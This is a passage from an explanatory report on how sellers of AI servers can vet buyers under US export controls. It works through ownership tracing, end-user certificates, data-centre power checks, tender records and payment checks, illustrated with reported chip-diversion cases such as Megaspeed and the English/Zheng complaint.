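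A second round of checks clears most of the wrongly flagged orders but also lets more diversions through. Suppose the distributor puts the 58 flagged orders through enhanced due diligence with the same error rates, and the errors are independent of the first round. About 6.4 diversions and 2.5 honest orders remain flagged, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged orders are diversions. But the distributor now stops only 6.4 of the 10 diversions, because it has wrongly cleared some in each round. Independence is also an optimistic assumption, because a front company with convincing papers is likely to pass both rounds.

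The distributor could lower its matching threshold to catch more diversions, but it would also get more false alarms. Staff who keep finding innocent explanations may check later flags less carefully.

### Tracing ownership to the ultimate parent

Whether a sale of AI chips needs a licence can depend on the buyer's ultimate owner, because the requirement has covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. Quartz (2026) relays a Reuters report on whether Chinese AI companies had still obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS responded with guidance restating the requirement.

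Take the eight-month-old Malaysian cloud company that wanted 40 servers, and suppose its ownership looks like this:

| Company | Main shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian cloud company (the buyer) | Singapore holding company | 60% |
| Singapore holding company | British Virgin Islands company | 70% |
| British Virgin Islands company | Shenzhen company on the Entity List | 100% |

The seller can buy the records for the first two rows from the Malaysian and Singapore registries. The third is harder to confirm because the British Virgin Islands do not publish companies' shareholders. The seller has to ask the buyer for a certified copy of the share register, or hope that the link appears in another public document, such as a stock exchange or court filing. If the buyer refuses to provide the copy, that is a red flag.

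There are two ways to read the completed chain. One is to multiply the stakes:

60% × 70% × 100% = 42%

The Shenzhen company owns all of the British Virgin Islands company, which has a majority in the Singapore company, which has a majority in the buyer. The majority holder at each link can normally appoint the directors, so the Shenzhen company controls the buyer. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives it only 42 percent of any profits the buyer distributes, which makes it look like a minority investor. A seller that wants to know who could order the servers moved should therefore check who holds the majority at each link instead of multiplying the stakes.

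### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List has traditionally covered only the companies named on it, so Aivres could still buy after Inspur was listed. On 30 September 2025 BIS published an interim rule called the Affiliates Rule, or the 50 percent rule. It would extend the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which that company owned at least half the shares, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by several listed companies would be added together, so holdings of 30 and 25 percent would be enough.

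BIS modelled the test on the Treasury's rule for sanctioned companies, which applies at each link in the ownership chain. The Malaysian buyer in the example would therefore be covered despite the 42 percent figure. A 49 percent stake would not trigger the automatic restriction, but BIS warned sellers to treat significant minority stakes as a red flag.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. The accompanying red flag on listed owners' stakes is suspended until the same date, and both will return then unless BIS acts again.

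The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because a foreign subsidiary of a listed Chinese company already needs a licence for them if its ultimate parent is in China. The rule would add most where the listed owner is based elsewhere. BIS added Megaspeed and its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a republished Reuters article, also mentions subsidiaries in Indonesia, Australia and the United States but does not include them among the additions. The Indonesian subsidiary needs a licence anyway because of its location. The Australian one may not need one if Megaspeed's owner really is Singaporean, and a list search on its name would find nothing, but the Affiliates Rule would have covered it.

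### What commercial platforms add

Few sellers could trace chains like these by hand for every order, so several companies sell software that does it. Sayari gathers corporate registrations and shipping records from many countries and links them into a searchable network. Kharon employs researchers who map the subsidiaries and associates of sanctioned parties. WireScreen focuses on Chinese companies, including their investors and their ties to the state and the military.

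Unlike a list search, these services can find a listed party that the customer has not mentioned. They might connect the Malaysian buyer to the Shenzhen company through a shared director, an old address or a past shipment, even if the buyer named only the Singapore holding company on the form. They can also alert the seller when an owner changes after the first check.

These platforms depend on the records they collect. If the British Virgin Islands link has never appeared in a public document, the software cannot find it. Registries may take weeks to publish a change, and a platform may take longer to copy it. Access can also shrink, as it did in 2023 when Chinese corporate-data services, including Wind and Qichacha, restricted what users abroad could see. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a platform with incomplete or outdated data may fail to identify sophisticated buyers behind complex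 structures. They suggest that BIS may eventually need to accredit platforms that meet minimum standards for coverage and analysis.

A blank result may therefore mean either that the customer has no hidden owner or that nobody has recorded one. This is easy to overlook when the software displays a green tick.

### Recording the decision

US rules require sellers to keep export records for five years. A useful vetting file contains the dated registry extract, the ownership chain, the lists searched and the reason for dismissing each match. "Different date of birth, confirmed from passport" is a better reason than "false positive" because another person, such as an auditor, can check it later.

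A customer's status can change between the order and the delivery. A seller that searched the Entity List for Megaspeed on 20 November 2026 would not have found it, but the company was on the list four days later. So the seller needs to repeat the search just before it ships. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the seller upload a standard form to a BIS website, attesting that it has screened the customer, verified its beneficial owners and resolved any red flags.

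### Metacarbon, the end user that was not at its address

Metacarbon was the declared end user in Singapore for a purchase of AI chips. BIS tried to verify the company and found that it did not exist at the address on file.

The purchase is probably part of the case involving ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California. The US Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* does not name Metacarbon, so the link is inferred from similar facts. Press accounts of the complaint say that ALX bought more than 200 H100s from Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, the two people who ran ALX, exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without a licence between October 2022 and July 2025. Officers arrested both in August 2025. Neither entered a plea at the first hearing, and the allegations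 are unproven.

If the inference is right, the case shows how little a list search can do against an invented or borrowed end user. The name "Metacarbon" would have matched nothing, because BIS had no reason to list a company that wasn't there. A registry extract might not have exposed it either, because a company that "did not exist at the address" could still have been registered in Singapore under that name with a different or outdated address. A phone call to the building's management or a visit would have been more informative, and either would cost little compared with the value of a single H100 server.

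The server maker could also have checked its direct customer more closely. According to the complaint, the founders set ALX up shortly after the chip controls began. Export records showed at least 21 shipments to freight-forwarding and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A server maker wouldn't normally see those records, but it could have found the founding date in California's business registry. It may have had less reason to look, because the sale itself was between two Californian companies.

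### Megaspeed and the question of control

Megaspeed is a harder case, because the company was real, had a registered office in a well-known Singapore tower and was not on any US list until November 2026. The dispute is about who owned or controlled it.

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International. It belonged to 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company, Huang Le Ltd., about five months after the US chip controls began. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023. In November 2023, Huang Le Ltd. sold it to a Singapore shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner. AsiaOne is evidently describing the same sale when it reports that Alice Huang transferred her ownership to a Singapore company called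 Swiftdata. She was still chief executive in June 2025, when American and Singaporean officials visited the company and interviewed her, and she formally left that August.

A seller following the usual steps could easily have approved Megaspeed. BIS recommends checking whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, and Megaspeed was seven years old by then. After November 2023, the share register led to a Singaporean owner. Only the company's history looked odd. It had been a Chinese gaming company's subsidiary, and within a year or so it had changed its name, its business and its owner twice. The last sale came days before the Nvidia appointment. Singapore's registry records former names and past filings, so a seller who looked beyond the current extract could have found some of this.

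At the time, whether sales to a Malaysian buyer needed a licence depended on the buyer's parent company. Aivres could lawfully sell Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate, billions of dollars' worth of servers for its own use if Tan was the true owner, but those sales may have needed licences if a Chinese company had kept control through a private arrangement.

The evidence suggests hidden control but is incomplete. Alice Huang kept running the company for more than a year and a half after selling it, though founders often stay on after a sale. Megaspeed also depended heavily on Alibaba. Reuters' source said that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity and took some of their assets as collateral. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business, which had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit (about $2.2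 billion) at the end of 2024. The source said such prepayments are common between data centres and their customers.

A pledge can give a lender a great deal of influence over a business and may let the lender take it over after a default. But the pledge does not make the lender a parent company, and a list of shareholders will not show the lender's influence or rights. Malaysia and Singapore require companies to register most such pledges, so a seller can find them if it searches the register of charges as well as the register of owners.

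Megaspeed says that its business was lawful. It also says that it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error and denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips. BIS needs only a significant risk of diversion to add a company to the Entity List, so a listing does not prove that the company diverted chips. Megaspeed's listing will still restrict its supply, because BIS is likely to refuse licences to deal with it (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

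Newer allegations concern buyers further down the chain. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that US prosecutors have added a Chinese national, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case against people affiliated with Super Micro. The prosecutors allege that he used his own companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. If so, a seller could have vetted those companies without coming across Megaspeed's name. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful systems, was at a Chinese data centre linked to Huang. That strengthens the suspicion about her, but the rack could have come from another supplier.

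### Chinese owners behind American addresses

Megaspeed's owner on paper was Singaporean, but public records showed that Nvidia's Californian partners in the CBS News report had Chinese owners. The passages Kenyon quotes describe one "preferred partner" in California as owned by a Chinese firm whose chief executive graduated from a Chinese military university. Another Californian company changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent.

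Kenyon introduces these companies as ostensibly US-owned, but CBS itself describes them as "U.S.-based, Chinese-owned". The licence requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies applies outside the United States, so a Californian subsidiary can generally buy chips for use in California without a licence but needs one to send them to an affiliate in Malaysia. The seller therefore has to know who owns the customer and where the chips will go, and an American address doesn't establish either.

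For a seller, the name change is the more useful of the two facts CBS found. A university degree is weak evidence of what a company will do with its servers. But a list search can miss a company under its new name when it would have caught the old one, and a registry extract showing former names costs almost nothing.

### The licensed buyer with an empty office

Government reviewers have also cleared companies that would worry a careful reseller. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) republishes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department approved in 2026 to build Nvidia's H200 chips into computers. Reporters visited its listed address in a Beijing industrial park and found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was not in the building's directory, and the nearby property management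 office had no record of it.

New Matrix was 17 months old and had little online presence. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund.

An empty office does not prove that the company is a front. The company might operate elsewhere and have neglected to update its address, and "ties" to a fund can mean anything from a controlling stake to a former colleague. The Commerce Department may also have known all this and approved the sale anyway, since the H200 policy allows sales to Chinese companies. But BIS tells sellers to check a company's age, its address and its online presence, which in this case was faint. A reseller that took the licence as evidence that someone had checked these details would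 have learned less about the company than the reporters did by visiting the building.

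## Checking the order against the customer's business and past contracts

A real, correctly registered company with no Chinese owners can still have no use for the servers it orders. So once a seller knows who the customer is, it needs to find out what the customer will do with the servers, whether the building that will house them can support them, and what the customer has bought before. The customer usually states the intended use in writing.

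### The end-user certificate

BIS suggests what an end-user certificate for AI chips should contain but leaves the form to the seller. A certificate that followed all its suggestions would include:

- what the customer will do with the chips: use them, hold them in stock, resell them to a named company or rent out computing on them
- the end user's name and address, if the end user is a different company
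- the addresses for delivery and installation
- the location of each company's headquarters, or its ultimate parent's
- a list of the goods with their export classification numbers
- a promise to obey the EAR and to keep the chips from military-intelligence and weapons programmes
- from a cloud company, a statement that it does not give Chinese companies access to the chips to train AI models
- the name, title, phone number, email address and signature of the person who certifies all this

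BIS tells sellers to check the answers for errors and omissions, and it treats a refusal to attest to any answer as a possible red flag.

In the arms trade, the importing country's government often issues the end-user certificate, and an embassy can confirm whether it is genuine. For AI chips, the customer signs it. If the sale goes through a reseller, the person who signs may not even work for the end user. Either way, all the information on the certificate comes from someone who gains from the sale, including the phone number the seller would call to check it.

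A certificate is still worth collecting. It commits the customer to one account that the seller can compare with later documents, and a false one gives prosecutors a specific lie to prove. But it says little about the end user until someone outside the deal confirms it. A seller could do that in four steps:

1. Find the end user's phone number independently, for instance through the company registry or the building's management.
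2. Speak to a director whose name appears in the registry extract.
3. Ask what the company has ordered, how much of it and for when, without supplying the answers.
4. Ask the data centre on the certificate whether it expects the delivery.

### The $170 million order for a Thai end user

A case that US prosecutors made public in March 2026 shows the difference outside confirmation can make. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* summarises the criminal complaints against Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. The complaints do not name the companies the three tried to buy from. The trade magazine CRN obtained a copy, and its *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case Linked To Supermicro Servers* concludes from a model number on a purchase order that the server maker was probably Super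 Micro. The chip designer was probably Nvidia.

English ran a Georgia company that advertised itself as a distributor and reseller of IT equipment and consumer electronics. His messages imply that the company was already one of the server maker's sales partners. In October 2023, he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company, and 600 of them contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China.

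Prosecutors allege that the group also prepared false company information. In June 2023 Kelly wrote in a group chat that "they" needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier.

The order ran into trouble in January 2024, the same month English paid more than $20 million towards it. A compliance review was coming up, and he asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to the emails about it. On 26 January the server maker replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. According to the complaint, Zheng's company supposedly sold electronics that help people reach their fitness goals, so it had no obvious role in a purchase of AI servers.

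In early February the chip designer did its own review and could not verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees voiced suspicions, and the server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money.

The two accounts differ on the size of the order. CRN describes a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 for 232 servers at $61.8 million. This was probably a first instalment of the 750 servers, since the $20 million payment is about a third of that price.

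In April 2024 English approached the same server maker again in the name of a second Thai company and signed an end-user certificate for it. The Department of Justice says this order was for 500 servers, while CRN reports 500 H100 chips, which would fill only about 62 servers. That sale also failed, but neither the department nor CRN explains why.

Nvidia told CRN that the complaint shows its due diligence works well. That is fair in the sense that no chips were shipped, but the certificate and company information did not stop the first order. An attempt to find the end user in Thailand did. Luck also helped, since the server maker seems to have noticed Zheng because English asked it to copy him in, and a more careful buyer would have kept him off the thread. It is also a little worrying that English could return within about two months with a new Thai name. BIS heard about the scheme in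 early 2024 from an anonymous email with screenshots.

The charges are unproven. English had also said in the chat that he wanted it in writing that nothing illegal was going on. In May, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

A year later, Lenovo received a similar assurance about a Thai end user. The Wire China, drawing on court documents, reports that a buyer named Hsu, of Hao Global, ordered 300 Nvidia baseboards carrying 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 chips for $55.6 million, and falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. They agreed to split the order into three transactions, the first for 32 baseboards to be ready for collection in February 2025. Lenovo went ahead with the sale, but BIS agents detained the chips when Hsu tried to export them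 through Atlanta.

The seller had two reasons to ask questions about the Lenovo order. First, it was for baseboards, which are circuit boards that hold eight chips each and can't run until somebody builds them into servers. A company that only wanted to run AI models would more likely order finished servers. Second, customer pickup from a warehouse meant the seller had no delivery of its own to the end user's address. Either could have an innocent explanation, such as a local assembler or a freight agent, but the seller could have asked for the assembler's name.

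A call to the end user works if the end user is invented or somebody has borrowed its name, but not if the end user is part of the scheme. In the $2.5 billion Super Micro case, the Department of Justice alleges that executives of the Southeast Asian buyer helped prepare the false records that presented it as the end user. Anyone who phoned those executives would have heard the same story. In such cases, the seller needs evidence that the buyer's staff can't supply, for example about whether the order makes sense for the business and the building.

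### Whether the business needs the chips

In a line-of-business check, the seller compares the order with what the customer does. It takes the declared use from the certificate and looks for evidence of it in company accounts, job advertisements, published research or the customer's product list. A university that declares medical research should have researchers who publish on it. A bank that plans to run its own AI models should employ people who can operate the servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend cross-checking declared uses against corporate records but rate the method's effectiveness as low.

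An order's configuration can reveal as much as its quantity. BIS guidance warns sellers about equipment that doesn't suit the declared location. A liquid-cooled rack ordered for an ordinary office floor would be an example.

Janford Realtor, of Tampa, Florida, looks like an easy case for this check. The Department of Justice alleges that its owners used it as a front to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that it never took part in a property deal despite its name. Gerut reports that, according to prosecutors, 400 A100 chips reached China this way between October 2024 and January 2025. An estate agency has no apparent use for 400 data-centre chips, enough for 50 servers.

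But prosecutors say that the man who supplied chips to the scheme, through an electronics company in Alabama, was one of the conspirators, so he would have had no reason to raise the question. A distributor or server maker further up the chain could have raised it, but it would have seen an order from an electronics company, the sort of business that buys chips. To find the mismatch, it would have had to ask for the next buyer's name.

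A buyer can also avoid a mismatch cheaply. Registering a company as a cloud provider costs no more than registering it as an estate agent, and a cloud provider can plausibly want almost any number of servers. The check is therefore least effective for the type of customer that places the largest orders.

The Super Micro case may be an extreme example. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) reports that people familiar with the matter identify the unnamed Southeast Asian buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company behind Thailand's national AI effort. No court has tested this suspicion. If it is right, a line-of-business check would not have flagged the order, since few companies in Thailand had a better reason to buy AI servers. The seller would have had to ask whether OBON needed that many.

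### Whether the building can run them

Servers need electricity, and a building has only so much of it. Nvidia gives 10.2 kilowatts as the maximum power of its own eight-chip H100 server, the DGX H100. The chips take 5.6 kilowatts of that, at 700 watts each, and the processors, memory, network cards and fans take the rest. Cooling the room and converting the power might add 30 percent:

10.2 × 1.3 ≈ 13.3 kilowatts per server

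A site with a 10-megawatt supply can therefore run about 750 servers:

10,000 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 750 servers, or 6,000 chips

The table applies the same figure to orders discussed earlier. It assumes that every server is an eight-chip H100 machine and, for the Super Micro case, that each server cost $300,000.

| Order | Servers | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| The young Malaysian cloud company's order | 40 | 0.5 MW |
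| Threshold for Chinese use in the November 2026 rule | 95 | 1.3 MW |
| Controlled servers in English's first order | 600 | 8 MW |
| All purchases in the Super Micro case | about 8,300 | 110 MW |

English's Thai customer would have needed 8 megawatts, most of the capacity of a large data centre. A company with such a building should not have been hard to find. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors count at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. At the same price, that is 1,700 servers, so an honest buyer would have needed to bring about 23 megawatts of capacity into use within weeks or leave much of this expensive equipment in storage. The estimate would not change much for newer servers, which draw more power but also cost more.

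Capacity checks on smaller orders need more care. Suppose the Malaysian cloud company rents a room with 400 kilowatts of power and already runs 15 servers there. Data centres usually quote tenants the power for the servers alone and handle the cooling themselves, so the right figure here is 10.2 kilowatts:

- Power in use: 15 × 10.2 = 153 kilowatts
- Power left: 400 − 153 = 247 kilowatts
- Room for: 247 ÷ 10.2 ≈ 24 more servers

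The company has ordered 40, which is 16 too many. It may have a second room or plan to rent one, and the seller can ask to see the contract. If it has neither, the seller should ask where the other 16 are going.

The seller can check these figures against the written confirmation that BIS recommends getting from the data centre. The confirmation should name the type of server, because many older data centres supply less than 10 kilowatts to a rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Such a data centre could be unable to run even one H100 server at full power in a rack, even if the building as a whole has megawatts of unused capacity.

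BIS set its 10-megawatt threshold for extra scrutiny in May 2025, and it now seems too high for identifying which sites need attention. The roughly 95 servers that can trigger a licence under the November 2026 rule need only about an eighth as much power.

The check detects only orders that are too big for the building. A buyer with a large, genuine data centre can pass it and divert every server. A buyer with a small one can pass by splitting its purchases among resellers. If ten resellers each receive an order for 40 servers for the same one-megawatt building, each will find that its order fits. Honest customers can also fail the check, because many order servers months before a new building has power. In that case, the seller could ask for the grid connection agreement and hold the shipment until the connection is live. Servers also rarely draw their maximum power, so operators can install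 more than the calculation allows. An order 10 percent over the limit therefore means very little, but one at three times the limit needs an explanation.

### Purchases before and after October 2022

BIS's red flags on purchases before and after October 2022 apply to nearly every young cloud company, so a seller needs a fuller purchase history to learn much about a customer. The seller could ask the customer for a list of earlier purchases, with dates, models, suppliers and the current location of each machine.

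Two customers that bought no AI chips before October 2022 might each order 40 servers now. The first bought eight servers in 2023 and 20 in 2024, and its data centre confirms that all 28 are running. The second bought 120 in 2025, 60 from each of two resellers, and rents a single room with 400 kilowatts of power. That is enough to run 39 servers, so at least 81 of the 120 must be somewhere else. The second customer is the greater worry, even though it has bought more servers.

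This comparison can also expose an order split among several sellers, but only if the seller learns of the customer's other purchases, which a diverter will leave off the list. Commercial databases of customs records may fill some gaps, but many countries do not release these records, and domestic sales never pass through customs.

### What suppliers and landlords can confirm

A lease or data-centre contract shows whether the customer has somewhere to put the servers and for how long. The seller can compare the tenant's name, the dates and the power allowance with the certificate. A six-month lease would be strange for machines that normally work for several years. The customer could forge the contract, so the seller should confirm these details with the landlord, using contact details it has found independently. The landlord usually has less to gain from the sale than the customer does,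 although it earns rent from the customer and may share an owner with it.

An earlier supplier can confirm that the customer took delivery and has asked for repairs since. Repairs are useful evidence because chips in use break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 percent a year needed replacing. At that rate, a customer running 120 servers, or 960 chips, would need between eight and nine replacements in two years:

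960 × 0.0045 × 2 ≈ 8.6

If the customer had asked for no replacements, the seller would have reason to wonder whether the servers were still there. Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems, so their owners have a reason not to ask for help. But the customer may have kept spares or used another repair company. The test is nearly useless for a customer with 40 servers, because about one in four honest customers of that size would need no replacement in a year.

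These inquiries can be difficult because supply contracts are often confidential and a rival supplier has little reason to help a competitor win an order. The seller can partly address this by requiring the customer to request the reference. If the customer agrees to share its bank records, they could show whether it has paid rent and earlier suppliers.

The seller must also check which company the history belongs to. English wrote to the others that he could not risk losing his partnership with the server maker. A good record as a partner was some evidence about his Georgia company, but none about the Thai company that was supposed to run the servers.

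### Public tender records

Chinese public bodies make many purchases by tender, and they publish a call for bids and later an award notice. The notice typically names the buyer, the winning supplier and the price, and sometimes the exact model. A seller vetting a reseller can search these notices for the Chinese names of the reseller and its affiliates, then check the buyers against the Entity List. If a Hong Kong reseller's sister company has supplied servers to the Harbin Institute of Technology, a listed university with close military ties, the seller has a strong reason to stop and ask questions.

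Researchers have used the same records to study who gets restricted chips. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined Chinese military purchases made in 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. These purchases came before the chip controls, so they are not evidence of smuggling, but they show that military buyers left a public trail that usually led to a Chinese intermediary.

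In April 2024, Reuters reported that a review of hundreds of tender documents had found ten Chinese organisations that obtained restricted Nvidia chips after the United States tightened its controls in November 2023. The chips were inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, and the eleven sellers were little-known Chinese retailers. Reuters could not determine whether the retailers had bought their stock before the rules changed.

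*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the newest of these studies, covers procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It was published by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. In that period, universities and research institutions in six cities bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million renminbi, or about $1.7 million. The sellers were often regional companies with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. Many of the chips were part of large orders covering many products and vendors. A seller that searches only the titles of tenders would miss them, so it has to read the item lists.

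The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin. C4ADS used corporate records to trace the supplier to Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology group, and found that the supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor in June 2026. A distributor that found this contract while checking an order from any company in that group would have good reason to ask who would get the chips.

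Some of the other examples are weaker. Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS lists a "facial recognition server" for Minzu University without identifying a chip. The purchase of a restricted chip in 2025 also doesn't prove that it was smuggled, since A100s could enter China lawfully until autumn 2022 and A800s for about a year longer.

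The total is also small. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, while estimates of the number smuggled in 2024 exceed 100,000. Private companies, which probably buy most of the diverted chips, do not have to publish tenders. The records are therefore a poor measure of the amount of diversion, but a seller can still use them to identify companies that supply restricted buyers.

Award notices have other limits for sellers. They appear only after the buyer has chosen its supplier, so a reseller's first sale to a military university will not show up in time. Authorities can also withdraw them. C4ADS cites its own stored copies of several tenders, which a reseller may no longer find online. A notice also names only the last seller, normally a company in China. If a Malaysian reseller shipped the servers to a Hong Kong trader who sold them to that company, the notice would not name the reseller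 or the trader.

### Customers with no history

None of the history checks work for a new company. The Malaysian cloud company is eight months old. It has no purchases from before October 2022, no earlier suppliers and no tenders, and its first order is large because a cloud business needs many servers before it can attract customers. It may say that its customers have asked for confidentiality. These facts fit a legitimate start-up and a front company equally well. An older company is not necessarily safer, since a diverter can take one over and give it a new line of business.

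To avoid supplying front companies without shutting honest new competitors out of the cloud market, a seller can look for evidence that is hard to fake. A real start-up should be able to produce engineers with traceable careers, a landlord who confirms the power supply and the move-in date, at least one prospective customer who will take a call, and a plan for connecting the servers to one another. A front company can invent some of this, but each item requires another person willing to lie or another document that somebody can check.

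The seller can also ship in stages. It might send the Malaysian company ten servers, wait for the data centre to confirm that they are running, and then send the other 30. At $300,000 each, the first shipment would put $3 million of equipment at risk instead of $12 million. In the Lenovo case, the first shipment held 256 of the 2,400 chips, though the order may have been split for another reason. But a diverter could install the first ten servers and wait for the rest, and an honest start-up might buy from a reseller that ships all 40 at once.

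## Following the money

A customer with no history still has to pay for its servers, so the seller can also check the payment. Financial-flow analysis covers whether the buyer can afford the order, where the money came from, whether the buyer is the company paying, and whether the terms make commercial sense. A hidden buyer can keep its name off the share register and the end-user certificate, but few front companies have millions of dollars of their own, so the money usually has to come from someone else. However, the seller sees only the last transfer, the one into its own account.

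### What a reseller can check

The young Malaysian company's 40 servers cost $12 million, at $300,000 each. If its registry extract shows that shareholders have put in $200,000, somebody else must be paying for most of the order. A bank, an investor or a future customer would be a normal source. The reseller can ask which it is, request the contract and confirm it with the other party. Credit reports are unlikely to help, because agencies compile them from filed accounts, court judgments and past payments, and an eight-month-old company has few of these.

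The reseller's bank statement normally shows the name of the account holder that sent a payment. If a Hong Kong trading company pays the Malaysian company's invoice, the reseller should hold the shipment until it knows how the two are linked. Some third-party payments are innocent, such as those from a leasing company that buys equipment for its clients. A reseller can also require in its contracts that all payments come from an account in the buyer's name. This costs almost nothing, but it doesn't stop a hidden buyer from funding that account.

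To judge the terms, the reseller can estimate how long an honest buyer would take to earn its money back. Suppose the company can rent out each of its 320 H100s for $2 an hour, 70 percent of the time:

320 × $2 × 8,760 hours × 0.7 ≈ $3.9 million a year

If power, space and staff cost $1 million a year, the company recovers its $12 million in about four years, which is slow but conceivable. If it agreed without haggling to pay $450,000 a server, it would need more than six years, and the reseller should ask whether it really plans to rent the machines out. Rental prices change quickly, so the estimate needs current ones. A customer that declines installation or maintenance is also giving up something useful, and BIS has long treated that as a red flag.

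The table compares the reseller's view with that of the buyer's bank.

| Question | What the reseller can see | What the buyer's bank can see |
|---|---|---|
| Can the buyer afford the order? | Filed accounts, credit reports and whatever the buyer discloses | The account's balance and daily movements |
| Where did the money come from? | The account that paid the invoice | The transfers into that account |
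| Is the payer the buyer? | The name on the incoming payment | Who opened the account and who can sign for it |
| Do the terms make sense? | The price, the deposit and any late changes | Whether the payment fits the buyer's other business |

A reseller can learn more about where a buyer's money comes from by asking for six months of bank statements. The buyer could alter them, so a reference sent directly by the bank is better evidence, though the bank will want the buyer's consent first.

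### What banks report, and to whom

Even banks see only part of a deal. Most international trade is done on open account, meaning the buyer pays an invoice by ordinary transfer and no bank looks at the shipping documents. The banks see two names, an amount and perhaps an invoice number. They learn more under a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents certain documents. A bank that examines those documents might notice that the goods are going to a freight forwarder.

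A US bank must generally file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, when it suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more. It has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that raised its suspicion, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. Investigators, including those at BIS, can search the reports in FinCEN's database.

The law forbids the bank to tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a report, and unauthorised disclosure is a crime. The ban covers telling the reseller, who may be a suspect. So if the reseller's bank reports a customer's payment, the reseller will usually see the money arrive as normal and may assume that nobody objected. Singapore and Malaysia have similar rules against tipping off.

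Banks pass information to the government, but very little of it reaches sellers. US law lets banks share suspicions about money laundering and terrorism with one another, but this arrangement does not cover hardware sellers. A reseller can send BIS a tip but has no general duty to report suspicious payments. American businesses must, however, report cash receipts above $10,000.

### What BIS and FinCEN tell banks to look for

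BIS and FinCEN first asked banks to watch for export-control evasion in a joint alert in June 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In May 2023 they added new red flags, including companies founded after the invasion, in countries that had not joined the controls, to trade in goods Russia needed. BIS used the same reasoning two years later when it told chip sellers to look at customers founded after October 2022.

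In November 2023, a joint notice widened the focus from evasion involving Russia to evasion worldwide. Some of its red flags resemble those BIS gives sellers, such as an undisclosed end user. Others concern payment, such as money coming from a company in a place known for transshipment, or a customer paying far more than the market price.

The notice also asks banks to put a code, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", in their reports so that analysts can find them. There is some evidence that banks respond to such requests. In about a year, FinCEN received reports under the Russian alerts covering nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. Some of those transactions were probably lawful, since banks file these reports on suspicion.

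BIS's October 2024 guidance to financial institutions dealt with the banks' own liability under the EAR, which forbid anyone to finance or service an item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. BIS recommended that banks check customers against its lists when opening an account and regularly afterwards. It recommended real-time checks only for cross-border payments, against a shorter set of names that included people who had lost their export privileges. A bank that finds a red flag after a payment should resolve it before handling more business for the same customer. One red flag is a last-minute change that moves a payment from a country of concern to another country or company.

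None of these documents was specific to AI chips, and a bank would find it hard to identify payments for the chips. AI servers share customs codes with ordinary computers, and a transfer marked "invoice 4471" could be for either. The guidance may help resellers indirectly, because a bank that follows it has a reason to ask who the end user is.

### Operation Gatekeeper

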